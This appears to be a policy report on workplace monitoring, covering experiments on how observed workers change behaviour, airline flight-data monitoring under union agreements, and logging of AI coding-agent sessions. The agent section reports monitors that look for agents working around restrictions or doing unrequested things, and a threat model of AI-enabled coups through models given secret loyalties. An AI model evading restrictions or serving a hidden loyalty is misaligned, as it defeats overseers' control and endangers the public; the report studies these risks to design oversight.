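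The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

Even so, workers switched to the AI's answer for 26.2 per cent of pictures when the specialist could see them do so, against 30.5 per cent when their switches were private. Visibility also lowered their final accuracy from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. It did not make them better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly reversed 14 per cent of the private group's switches, that group's accuracy gains fell to almost exactly the level of the visible group's.

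The workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose one trait to emphasise in their public feedback on the platform. When the feedback was also going to mention their AI use, 26 per cent chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 12 per cent otherwise. Their worry was reasonable, because when some of them were later paid to predict other workers' performance accurately, they gave lower ratings to people who relied on AI. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

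Employers have good reason to log how often reviewers override an AI, but logging is a problem for human oversight. Almog's results suggest that reviewers who know about the log may reject some good recommendations to look independent, without catching any more bad ones. The harm depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the reviewers. In this task the AI was more accurate than any of the workers on their own, so most of the extra rejections were mistakes.

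*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of about 5,000 employees who had access to an internal AI assistant at a large medical-device company in China. Only 14.8 per cent tried it in the first month, March 2025. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a formal warning, and repeat offenders were fined 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

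By the end of June, 59 per cent had used the assistant. But among those active in a given month, 12 per cent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent submitted no more than 220. Employees sent more than twice as many queries per day at the end of the month as at the beginning. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and found that 31 per cent were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

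In July, after branches complained that the target took too much time, head office halved it. Head office announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, so some branches waited for confirmation. Nineteen adopted the new target at once, while 15 enforced the old one until the end of the year. This let Gong and colleagues compare similar branches under different targets.

With the lower target, each employee submitted about 29 fewer AI queries a month, a drop of 30 per cent. About 26 of the 29 were repeated or off-task, so the company had been paying staff to produce queries it did not need. Useful queries barely changed, and salespeople sold 7 per cent more, although the sales figures come from only eight branches.

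This study concerns a quota enforced by fines, so it does not show what would happen if an employer only counted queries. Together with Almog's experiment, though, it suggests that people shift their behaviour towards what they believe the observer wants. The freelancers used AI less than would have benefited them, and the company's employees pretended to use it more than they did.

### What makes monitoring easier to accept

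The last of Schlund and Zitek's experiments tested whether people accept monitoring more readily if its purpose is to help them improve. They asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone, with either an algorithm or a person analysing a sample of their calls. The purpose was either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback for their own development. The table shows the average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

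| Purpose and monitor | Sense of autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, by an algorithm | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Evaluation, by a person | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Development, by an algorithm | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Development, by a person | 3.03 | 4.55 |

Intention to quit depended more on the purpose of the monitoring than on whether an algorithm or a person did it. Using an algorithm for development instead of evaluation lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points. Having a person evaluate performance instead of an algorithm lowered it by only 0.28 points, which could have been chance.

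These are the stated intentions of people paid 60 cents to answer questions about a hypothetical job. Even the group with the friendliest version leaned towards quitting, although the reason may be the telephone sales work more than the monitoring. Schlund and Zitek also warn that employers who describe monitoring as developmental and then use it to judge people may face a severe backlash. Employers therefore need a way to make the promise credible, which is one aim of airlines' agreements with pilots' unions.

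Explaining monitoring to employees helps less than employers might hope. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining its scope and purpose raised employees' acceptance by about 70 per cent, but employees who accept monitoring may still behave differently under it. Almog tested a reassuring message by telling half of the freelancers whose AI use was visible that the specialist also knew about their strong record on the platform. These freelancers avoided the AI just as much as the other half. Many said the message had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

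Thiel and colleagues also recommend giving employees a say in what the employer may monitor. This is sensible advice, but their experiment did not test it. They tested respectful treatment and a promised payment. The OECD's experiment in three German firms came closer by testing consultation, but its reported results cover job quality and productivity, not evasion.

There is also little evidence on whether letting workers see their own data helps. The sheriff's deputies in South Carolina who could see their Truleo ratings behaved more professionally, by the software's own measure. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) presents a prototype that gives office workers daily feedback on their activity and lets them control the sensors around them. Its developers were still preparing the main study, so it is too early to know whether such controls reduce resistance.

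Workers may care most about whether an employer interprets their data sensibly. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European online workers three times and argue that compliance depends partly on whether the software takes workers' data out of context. A worker who can explain a record, for instance by noting that a ten-minute gap was a customer call, has less reason to avoid creating the gap. This is an inference from a survey and should be tested in a workplace.

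### What happens to the records

Monitoring data can become misleading without anyone falsifying them. Staff at the Chinese company did make the recorded queries, and Almog's freelancers did reject the AI's recommendations. But the query counts no longer measured how useful staff found the assistant, and the rejections no longer showed what the freelancers thought of the AI's answers.

Gong and colleagues could detect the problem because staff made little effort to hide it. The company enforced only the number of queries, so nobody needed to make them look plausible. If it had scored the content, staff would presumably have written sensible-looking questions whose answers they did not need, which would be much harder to recognise than exact repeats. An employer can still look for traces such as totals that cluster just above a target or activity that surges before a deadline.

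Some activity moves out of the monitor's sight. In the caption experiment, workers with an AI grader pasted text into 20 per cent of their captions, compared with 10 per cent for workers with a human grader. Pasting suggests that they had written the text elsewhere, perhaps with an AI tool. Most of the pasting came from 26 people who pasted in almost every round, so the difference between the groups amounts to about ten more habitual pasters in the AI-graded group, which makes the result less certain than the total of 4,160 captions might suggest.

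Asking workers afterwards does not reliably show who used AI. Only 13 of the 208 admitted to using a tool like ChatGPT. The number rose to 29 when Almog and colleagues offered a dollar to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would classify any of their captions as AI-written. Even then, only half of the 26 workers who habitually pasted in text admitted to using AI.

The main risk with session logs is therefore that employers use them to judge the people who appear in them. Engineers may send pointless prompts if their manager counts them, or write prompts with the manager in mind if the manager reads them. The log should remain a reliable record of the commands the agent ran, since engineers cannot easily alter those, but it will become a poorer guide to why they asked for them. This is an extrapolation from experiments on captions, pictures and query quotas, none of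 which involved AI agents.

As a partial remedy, the telemarketing company phoned some of the donors to check whether the pledges its employees reported were real. An employer could similarly compare a sample of session logs with what changed in the company's systems, and check whether staff are reaching those systems through tools that leave no log.

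## Flight-data monitoring under agreements with pilots' unions

People in the experiments minded monitoring less when its purpose was to help them improve, but staff have little reason to trust an employer's promise to use the data only for that. Airlines have had to make such a promise believable. They routinely analyse recorded data from ordinary flights, a practice called flight data monitoring in Europe and Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) in the United States. Pilots' unions once feared the practice but now defend it.

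### From the aircraft to the safety office

Every airliner carries a flight data recorder built to survive a crash. For routine analysis, many airlines use a quick access recorder instead, because staff can download its data easily. Some quick access recorders store more than 2,000 measurements, such as airspeed, bank angle and engine power, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004). They take most measurements once a second. The data describe the aircraft and do not include the pilots' voices.

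The data go to an office, usually in the airline's safety department, where software compares each flight with limits the airline has set. In the FAA's example, the software counts every bank steeper than 45 degrees, and a bank of 60 degrees may lead the office to contact the crew. Other typical events are fast approaches, heavy landings and stall warnings, according to *Annex II to ED Decision 2021/005/R* (2021) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

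An analyst then checks whether the event was real, because an aircraft that seems to drift away from its runway may be moving across to a parallel one. The software also takes the same measurements from every flight, such as the highest speed on final approach, so the airline can see how its pilots normally fly. The FAA considers these combined figures more useful than the details of a single flight for finding the causes of systemic problems.

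During the first stage of processing, the software hides anything that could identify the crew. One person, the gatekeeper, can restore the link between the data and the crew for a limited time. The gatekeeper is typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, and nobody may follow up on an event with an individual pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees.

### What the unions got in writing

AVweb's *FOQA*, an article from the early years of the American programmes, explains why unions and some airlines hesitated to take part. The FAA was expected by law to prosecute deviations that affect safety, yet it was encouraging airlines to collect records of those deviations. Pilots also worried about lawsuits and publicity. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) addressed the fear of prosecution by limiting the agency's powers. The table lists the main American and European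 rules.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 14 CFR 13.401 (US) | The FAA may not use data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts |
| 14 CFR Part 193 (US) | The FAA must protect the programme data it receives from public disclosure |
| ORO.AOC.130 (EU) | Airlines must monitor flight data on aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kg, in a non-punitive way that protects the source of the data |
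| AMC1 ORO.AOC.130, point (k) (EU and UK) | Management and crew representatives must sign a procedure that keeps crew identities confidential |

The last entry is an "acceptable means of compliance", the standard way to meet the binding rule above it, but an airline may propose an alternative. The UK kept the EU's text, which appears in the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*. The signed document must state which positions in the company have access to the data, how long the airline keeps them, how it obtains the crew's account and when confidentiality ends. Any retraining must be constructive and non-punitive.

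American airlines do not have to monitor flight data. The US rule restrains only the FAA and does not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot over a bad landing. American pilots therefore depend on the agreement their union negotiates, which the FAA describes in its guidance as crucial for winning pilots' support.

IFALPA's *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023), by the international federation of pilots' unions, shows what unions ask for. Under the template, the airline keeps no record on a pilot's personal file and may not punish a pilot who declines an interview. Both sides audit the agreement. Either side can revoke it by proving misuse of the data, and the people responsible must answer for the misuse. This gives the protections some force, because an airline that used the data to punish pilots could lose the programme.

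### How an airline handles one unstable approach

Suppose an airline has signed IFALPA's template. One of its jets arrives too high, and the crew descends at 1,400 feet per minute to get back to the correct path. The airline's limit on approach is 1,000, so the software flags an unstable approach, meaning the aircraft's speed, descent or configuration is outside the limits as it nears the runway. The analyst sees the aircraft type and airport but no names, and confirms that the sensors were working.

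The system closes most events automatically. This one is serious enough for the monitoring group to discuss. The programme's manager, the representative for that type of aircraft and the union's representative agree that the union should call the captain. The data show how fast the aircraft descended but not why. The captain, who could refuse to talk without penalty, explains that air traffic control kept the aircraft high and then turned it towards the runway late. The union's representative sends the group a report without names and gives the crew a copy.

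Meanwhile the analyst compares average descent rates below 2,000 feet by airport and aircraft type. If every type descended steeply at this airport, the likely cause would be the arrival route or the controllers, and the airline could raise it with the controllers. Only one type does, so the training department adds late descents to the next simulator sessions for all pilots of that type, without learning which captain took the call.

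If the group thought the captain needed extra practice, it could ask for that too, but the template does not allow the session to be a test or a punishment. IFALPA also warns that making too many calls would reduce their value, and wants the group to keep count.

### Where the protection ends

The exceptions vary more than the basic design. The FAA can act on criminal or deliberate acts. The text the CAA uses lets an airline withdraw confidentiality for gross negligence or a "significant continuing safety concern". This is wider because it could cover a well-meaning pilot who keeps making the same dangerous mistake. IFALPA's template lists no grounds but requires the monitoring group to agree unanimously that it needs to identify a crew. The union sits in the group, so it has a veto. Only the union's representative may then identify the crew, who may bring a union representative to any interview.

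Different rules apply to accidents and serious incidents. European crews must report serious incidents themselves, and investigators' claims on the recorder take precedence over the agreement. Under IFALPA's template, a pilot who files a required report only after the union asks for it is treated as having filed it on time.

Flight data has less protection in court. U.S. law restricts the FAA from disclosing FOQA data, but a judge can still order an airline to produce its own records. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to shield safety reports by Comair's pilots from lawsuits over a crash that had killed 49 people. Those were voluntary written reports rather than flight data, but pilots had filed them on a similar understanding.

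Removing names also works badly at small airlines. During a consultation on new European rules, one commenter said that everyone involved in a small operator's flights inevitably has access to identified data. In its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025), EASA replied that even there the operator should restrict access to authorised people. That is reasonable, but it replaces anonymity with trust in a few colleagues. The same set of comments included a proposal to let management adopt the procedure alone if it could not agree with crew representatives. EASA did not adopt the proposal, noting that the requirement had applied for more than ten years with "very few reported difficulties".

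These protections reduce the public's access to safety information. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an order of October 2026 that exempts other safety information from freedom-of-information requests if companies share it through a partnership between government and industry. The protection may last indefinitely. It does not cover possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse, and the FAA may still publish figures that don't identify anyone.

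### Whether the programmes make flying safer

Regulators and unions both believe that the programmes prevent accidents. In 2004 the FAA said that wide adoption could significantly reduce accident rates, citing foreign airlines' experience and its own studies. In March 2026 the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents more than 80,000 pilots in the United States and Canada, credited American aviation's safety partly to such programmes. Jangelis (2026), writing for the union, asked the FAA to keep reviewing and approving the programmes, arguing that FAA-approved plans help build pilots' trust.

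The belief that these programmes prevent accidents rests more on expert judgement than on measurement. Accidents are so rare that a single airline could hardly detect a change in its own rate, and aircraft, warning systems and training improved over the same years. Airlines that volunteered for monitoring may also have been more careful to begin with. In Europe the programmes are compulsory for large airliners, which leaves no obvious group for comparison. The best argument for the programmes is that they can reveal hazards no single crew would have noticed, such as a pattern of steep descents at one airport.

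However, a programme detects only the events its software is set to flag. After a serious incident in March 2017, when an Air France Airbus A340 was taking off from Bogotá, French investigators recommended that European airlines add indicators of take-off performance, covering at a minimum unusually long take-offs. British investigators made a similar recommendation after an incident in Finland in 2021. EASA concluded that its rules lacked both a minimum list of risks to monitor and minimum standards for collecting and analysing the data.

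EASA's new standards apply from December 2027. Airlines will have 22 days, or ten flights, to notice that an aircraft has stopped supplying data, and then 120 days to fix the fault. EASA plans no specific evaluation of the changes, so they are unlikely to produce better evidence on accidents.

Under the new standards, airlines should also keep at least 80 per cent of their flight data for two years to follow long-term trends, account for seasonal variation and test new event definitions. Amazon kept scanner data for only 31 days, but those data were tied to individual workers. Stored flight data could also be traced to individual crew members if a manager could match them with the crew roster. IFALPA notes that combining data can identify people, and wants each airline and union to define what counts as identifiable.

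Confidentiality also hinders safety work. An analyst who cannot see who was flying cannot easily check whether steep descents follow short overnight rests or a gap in training. EOFDM's *Breaking the silos*, a guide from a forum of European airlines, has a chapter on this conflict between confidentiality and wider use of the data.

### The recordings that pilots still resist

Cockpit voice recorders capture the pilots' conversation. American rules long required them to keep only the last two hours, with new sound overwriting the old. Accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted 25 hours. Air Data News' *FAA mandates 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new aircraft* explains that this was mainly because crews and airlines often recognise an incident only after landing or even after later flights, when the audio may be gone.

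The best-known recent loss of cockpit audio came after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024. Everyone had noticed the emergency, but nobody cut power to the recorder in time. The audio was overwritten, which hindered the investigation into the crew's difficulties in communicating. In July 2026 the FAA advised airlines to switch off the recorder's power after such events (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*).

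Pilots' unions argued that 25 hours of audio would intrude much further on crews' privacy and make misuse or leaks more likely. The two-hour loop protected crews in a way that no agreement could, because nobody can misuse a recording that no longer exists. But it also erased evidence, and relying on someone to remember to pull a circuit breaker after an emergency is a poor substitute for a longer recording.

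The investigators won this dispute for new aircraft. Congress required the change in 2024, and the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) put it into regulation in February. The requirement covers commercial aircraft for 30 or more passengers built from 16 May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026).

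Cameras have met firmer resistance. The NTSB has recommended cockpit image recorders since 2000, because sound and flight data do not always show what the pilots saw or who moved a control. The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad in June 2025 revived the argument. According to the investigators' preliminary report, both engines' fuel switches moved to the cut-off position just after take-off. On the audio, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. Willie Walsh, who then headed IATA, the airlines' trade association, said video would probably have helped the investigators.

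American pilots' unions replied that existing recorders provide enough information, that cameras would invade crews' privacy, and that airlines or the media could misuse the footage. ALPA preferred to record more and better flight data. The claim that existing recorders are enough is least convincing in a case like Ahmedabad, where the open question was whose hand was on a switch. The fear of leaks is harder to dismiss, since a video of a crew's last minutes would be worth a great deal to some news outlets, and nobody could withdraw it once it was out. A camera aimed at the switches and instruments rather than at faces might address much of the concern about both privacy and misuse.

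Pilots' different reactions to these devices make sense. An airline can still learn from a descent rate after removing the pilots' names, but removing names from a recorded conversation does not make it anonymous. In the German headset case, supervisors could recognise colleagues by voice.

### What other workplaces lack

Pilots had the bargaining power to get these terms. European rules require their representatives' signature, and American airlines that wanted a FOQA programme needed their union's cooperation. By contrast, Seattle's police department brought in its software without telling the guild, and Meta's American staff had no representatives to sign an agreement for them.

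Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to want the monitoring to work, because they die in the same crashes as their passengers. A programmer who approves an AI agent's harmful command may lose their job but will seldom die as a result, and might reasonably see the log as a risk with no matching benefit.

Flight monitoring also relies on a short list of events that both sides can define in numbers, using aircraft manuals and the airline's own procedures. Even so, the FAA estimates that airlines need three to six months between the first recorded data and the official start of a programme, and says that checking the data usually takes longer than expected. No manual yet sets a numeric limit, such as a 45-degree bank, for an employee's instructions to an AI agent, so an employer that wants a gatekeeper for agent logs would first have to agree with its staff on which events justify a call.

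## Watching AI agents and the staff who direct them

In March 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI models check almost every session in which its staff work with coding agents. A month earlier The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to look for employees who leaked to the press. Nobody has shown a link between the two systems, but both cover OpenAI's staff. A full record of agents' work is also a detailed record of the staff who direct them, so someone has to decide who may read it and why.

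### OpenAI's two systems

The monitoring that OpenAI disclosed in March covered 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. The company was still working to include the rest, which came mainly from custom or local set-ups. A model checks the whole session, including what the employee typed, and passes the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI is looking for cases where AI agents work around restrictions or do things that nobody asked for, rather than for faults in its staff.

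Such monitoring is recent. In April 2025, the British AI safety company Apollo Research noted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that AI companies did not appear to monitor the internal use of their own models.

OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT to search for leakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarises a report by The Information. When a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It identifies files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The Information relied on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

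The Decoder does not list agent sessions among the material this tool can search, and no source shows that the security team used them to find a leaker. But staff can't check this themselves. If OpenAI stored session logs where the tool could reach them, the search for leakers would cover them without a new policy.

### What a session log shows about a person

People who direct an agent write down many things they used to keep in their heads. The log records every instruction word for word, every approval or refusal, and the time of each. A manager could work out from a few weeks of sessions when someone starts and stops work, which parts of the job they find hard, and how often they broke something and had the agent repair it. Some private text also ends up in the log by accident, such as a password in a pasted file or a remark about a colleague.

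In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for such sessions. Each request would be tagged with a project, a task, a coded developer name, the number of retries and a cost in dollars. They want companies to use the record for coaching and controlling costs, but one of their examples shows how easily it could be used to rank engineers. A senior and a junior engineer use the same agent on the same kind of bug. The senior gets an accepted fix in two or three requests, while the junior needs nine on average and aborts three. Someone reading the logs could also find that, of two engineers who delivered the same number of fixes, one used five times as many tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

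The record can also mislead. Hou and colleagues tested their format for 93 days on 51 sessions with 6,775 requests. Their gateway, a program that logs requests on the way to the AI provider, recorded only 91 of the requests because the others ran under subscriptions that bypass it. They also point out that an abandoned task looks the same in the log as one whose result has not arrived yet. An employer judging people by such logs might count a task as a failure even though the engineer finished it the next morning.

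Approvals are particularly easy to misread. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide what an agent may do, argues that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily because they trust the agent more. For example, a programmer who gives 200 approvals in one afternoon may be rushing to meet a deadline.

In the EU, a session log that a company can trace to an employee is personal data, just like the records from Amazon's scanners. Replacing the name with a code does not change this if someone at the company can look up whose code it is. Employees can therefore ask for a copy of their own sessions.

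### The case for watching the people too

An employer can hardly judge an agent's actions without knowing what the employee asked it to do. If an agent deletes a table of customer records, it may have made a serious error or followed an instruction exactly. In the research behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model therefore graded each flagged session twice, once for harm and once for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A log without the employee's instructions would protect privacy better, but nobody could use it to tell an agent's error from an instruction it followed.

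Approvals also need checking, because many people give them without reading. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it acts, and they approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users don't read them. In an experiment Anthropic commissioned, a research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

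Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with access to a company's live systems. Real staff may well do better, but an employer could rely on them only if they did several times better.

Developers who review an AI agent's code carefully do not always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices did this more often than other developers. The participants were volunteers recruited largely through LinkedIn and the research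 platform Prolific, so the exact share may not hold for developers in general.

Agents' requests for approval are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with users' review of agents' actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

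These studies give employers good reason to check whether approval works, but much less reason to track which employees approved what. If 910 out of 1,053 people let a dangerous command through, an employer that disciplined the ones it noticed would be punishing normal behaviour. It would gain more by sending staff fewer, clearer approval requests. Automatic checks also help with privacy, because a programmer who no longer approves 200 commands a day leaves no record of how quickly they clicked.

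Deliberate misuse is a better reason to watch people. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report from Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. The group could, for example, train an AI system with a "secret loyalty", a hidden aim of serving a particular person. Forethought sees insiders as the most significant threat here, especially senior executives who can demand access that others would not get. It recommends that AI companies log internal use and compare it with each user's role and duties, since some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions. It also recommends requiring several people to approve the riskiest work, and more if the work needs a lot of computing power.

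*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes similar checks. Staff would get access to the most capable systems only if their work required it. A board, preferably made up of outsiders, could review usage daily and regularly audit who has which permissions, and software could lock out anyone who broke the rules. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers report whether they log all internal interactions, whether they test their defences against insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service, and whether staff have a confidential way to say that someone is targeting them. The last item is sensible because an engineer under pressure from a foreign government may need help before doing anything that could appear in a log.

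Outsiders see little of what happens inside AI companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties begin when a company releases a system to the public. If someone misused an unreleased model, the company's own logs might be the only evidence.

In 2025 Forethought judged that AI was still too limited to help much with a coup, but models have become far more capable since then. Employers also have reason to want these logs for much more common problems, such as a salesperson who asks an agent to export the customer list the week before joining a competitor.

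### What staff and the public could lose

Suppose an engineer at an AI company suspects that a manager has altered the results of a safety test. The quickest way to check is to ask a coding agent to compare the published figures with the raw data. The session log then records the engineer's name, the date and exactly what the engineer suspected. If a newspaper later reports the story, anyone with access to the logs could find the likely source within minutes.

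An engineer who knows this may never run the comparison. The public then loses a warning, and so does the company, because most people who notice a problem would probably rather raise it internally first. In 2017, the Article 29 Working Party expected monitoring to discourage people from reporting a superior's wrongdoing. The size of the effect at AI companies is uncertain, since experiments on monitoring have mostly involved tasks such as writing captions, in which participants had nobody to report.

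Staff may also judge the risk by what has happened to colleagues. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written a memo on the company's security against adversaries like China. A spokesperson said the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo, according to Digital Trends. Colleagues who are unsure whether this is true have a reason to be careful about what they type.

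Safety researchers would probably trigger more flags than other staff, because they build deliberately flawed models to study them and test whether systems can do dangerous things. Forethought admits that this legitimate research is hard to distinguish from illegitimate attempts to train a model without safeguards. If flags counted against people, a company would discourage the work that makes its systems safer.

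Honest mistakes are affected similarly. An engineer whose agent has damaged a database can report it at once or wait to see whether anyone notices. Airlines promise pilots a non-punitive process partly so that they will explain what went wrong. An engineer without such a promise has a strong incentive to wait, and the damage may spread in the meantime.

If executives run the monitoring alone, the people Forethought considers most dangerous control the records of everyone who might expose them. Forethought acknowledges that a leader intent on gaining power could remove technical safeguards, although the downsides of doing so would grow. It therefore wants trusted outsiders to have access to the logs and whistleblowers to be protected. Apollo's proposal includes an anonymous reporting platform run by an independent third party and a ban on retaliation, with penalties for violations.

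The arguments for watching people justify recording the sessions much more than they justify letting managers read the logs. Nearly all the harm to whistleblowers and safety staff comes from who can read those logs.

### What the AI Act requires

Four articles of the AI Act deal with logs and human oversight. Three bind the provider (the system's developer) and one binds the deployer (here, the employer).

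| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work |

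These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, and AI used for certain listed purposes. The National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these purposes. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent is not.

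A coding agent at a water company will probably stay outside the rules too. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that narrow the meaning of "safety component". According to the recitals, a system counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and not if it only assists users or automates tasks.

The tool that checks the agent may be high-risk even if the agent is not, because the Act's employment category includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. That category probably excludes a tool that only looks for faults in the agent, but probably includes one that the employer also uses to look for staff who misuse the agent, as Forethought recommends. The employer would then have to keep the monitoring tool's logs and have competent people oversee it.

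The duties are not yet in force. Under the amended Act, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market or in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer that introduces a monitoring tool in 2026 might therefore avoid Article 26 for years if it never changed the tool's design significantly, but that seems unlikely because companies often switch to newer AI models, and a new model might well count as a significant change.

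Under a weaker duty that already covers every AI system, including coding agents, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. These could include teaching staff when to refuse an agent's request. Article 14 is more specific for high-risk systems and requires that overseers be able to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this awareness will not be enough to prevent over-reliance in someone who has already handled dozens of requests that day.

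According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. The Act also doesn't specify how much most logs must contain about the people involved. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where Article 12 expressly requires the log to identify the people who verified the result. An employer therefore cannot cite the Act as a reason to keep everything its staff typed. The Act sets no minimum for a coding agent that is not high-risk, so the employer must justify the whole storage period under the GDPR.

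Article 26 also gives workers fewer rights than many already have under national law. It requires employers to inform workers but not to consult them. National consultation and veto rights still apply.

### A worked example: 50 flags a day

Suppose 500 employees each run 20 agent sessions a day, and an automatic monitor flags 0.5 per cent of those 10,000 sessions. That is 50 flags a day, or 11,000 in a year of 220 working days, an average of 22 per employee. These invented numbers show how quickly a seemingly low rate adds up. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flag would need more than eight hours a day.

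If every flag were recorded under a staff member's name, nearly everyone would soon have a file. The files would also be poor evidence of who was careless. Even if all 500 people behaved the same way, their counts would differ by chance, with about 95 per cent of them getting between 13 and 31 flags a year. A manager who compared someone with 14 flags to someone with 30 might mistake that chance difference for a sign of a problem employee.

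Now suppose the reviewer sees the sessions without names and can get a name only after confirming that something went wrong and that the employee needs to be asked about it. If the reviewer confirms 2 per cent of the flags, there would be one such case a day, or 220 a year. If these cases were spread randomly, about 180 of the 500 employees would hear from the reviewer at least once in a year. Many of these conversations would be about the agent, such as whether the employee had noticed a certain command.

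The names of employees in the other 10,780 flagged sessions would stay hidden. A reviewer might still recognise a colleague by their project or writing style, so using reviewers from another department or site would help.

The law would affect this scheme in several ways:

- In Germany, the employer would need the works council's consent or a ruling that replaces it. Hiding the names would probably not avoid this, because someone could still restore them.
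- In France, the employer would have to consult the CSE before logging starts, probably even if it called the scheme a pilot.
- Under data minimisation, the employer would have to explain why it keeps the 9,950 sessions a day that the monitor did not flag. As with Amazon's scanner data, it would need a reason for each use and each storage period.
- Under the emotion ban, as the Commission reads it, the monitor could look for anger or bad intentions in the wording of instructions but not in an employee's voice or typing rhythm.

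### What each safeguard costs oversight

Employers can protect staff in many ways without giving up the logs, but some protections weaken oversight much more than others.

| Safeguard | What staff gain | What oversight loses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | Managers and other search tools cannot browse sessions | A little time when investigators combine evidence |
| Hidden identities | Reviewers judge the action without knowing who was involved | Context, such as whether the task was part of the person's job |
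| A gatekeeper who can restore names | Nobody learns a name without giving a reason | Speed, and perhaps impartiality |
| Short retention | Old mistakes disappear | Evidence of slow misuse, or of misuse that someone discovers late |
| A ban on use in appraisal | Less pressure to look good in the log | Very little |
| A protected route for whistleblowers | A way to report wrongdoing without fear of a search | Some ability to trace leaks |
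| Worker representatives as auditors | A check on whether management keeps its promises | Staff time, and a few more people with access |

Hou and colleagues also suggest collecting data only from developers who opt in and letting them withdraw later. That suits a coaching tool, but it would undermine a system meant to catch misuse, because anyone planning to steal data would decline. Their other proposals would interfere less with catching misuse. Managers would see only figures for groups large enough to hide individuals, and companies would delete raw transcripts after a set time and never use the data to rank people.

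Banning the use of logs in staff appraisals would probably improve the logs, because staff would have less reason to write their instructions with a manager in mind. The ban needs an exception for deliberate misuse, like the one in the American rules on flight data. It also needs the other safeguards, because managers will find the ban harder to break if they cannot see staff names.

Hou and colleagues keep transcripts on the developer's own computer, which protects them from managers but lets a dishonest developer delete the evidence. A separate server run by a small team would be better for oversight. Meta's leak shows that this is not enough if one researcher can copy the data elsewhere, so the server should also record who opens each session, using individual accounts.

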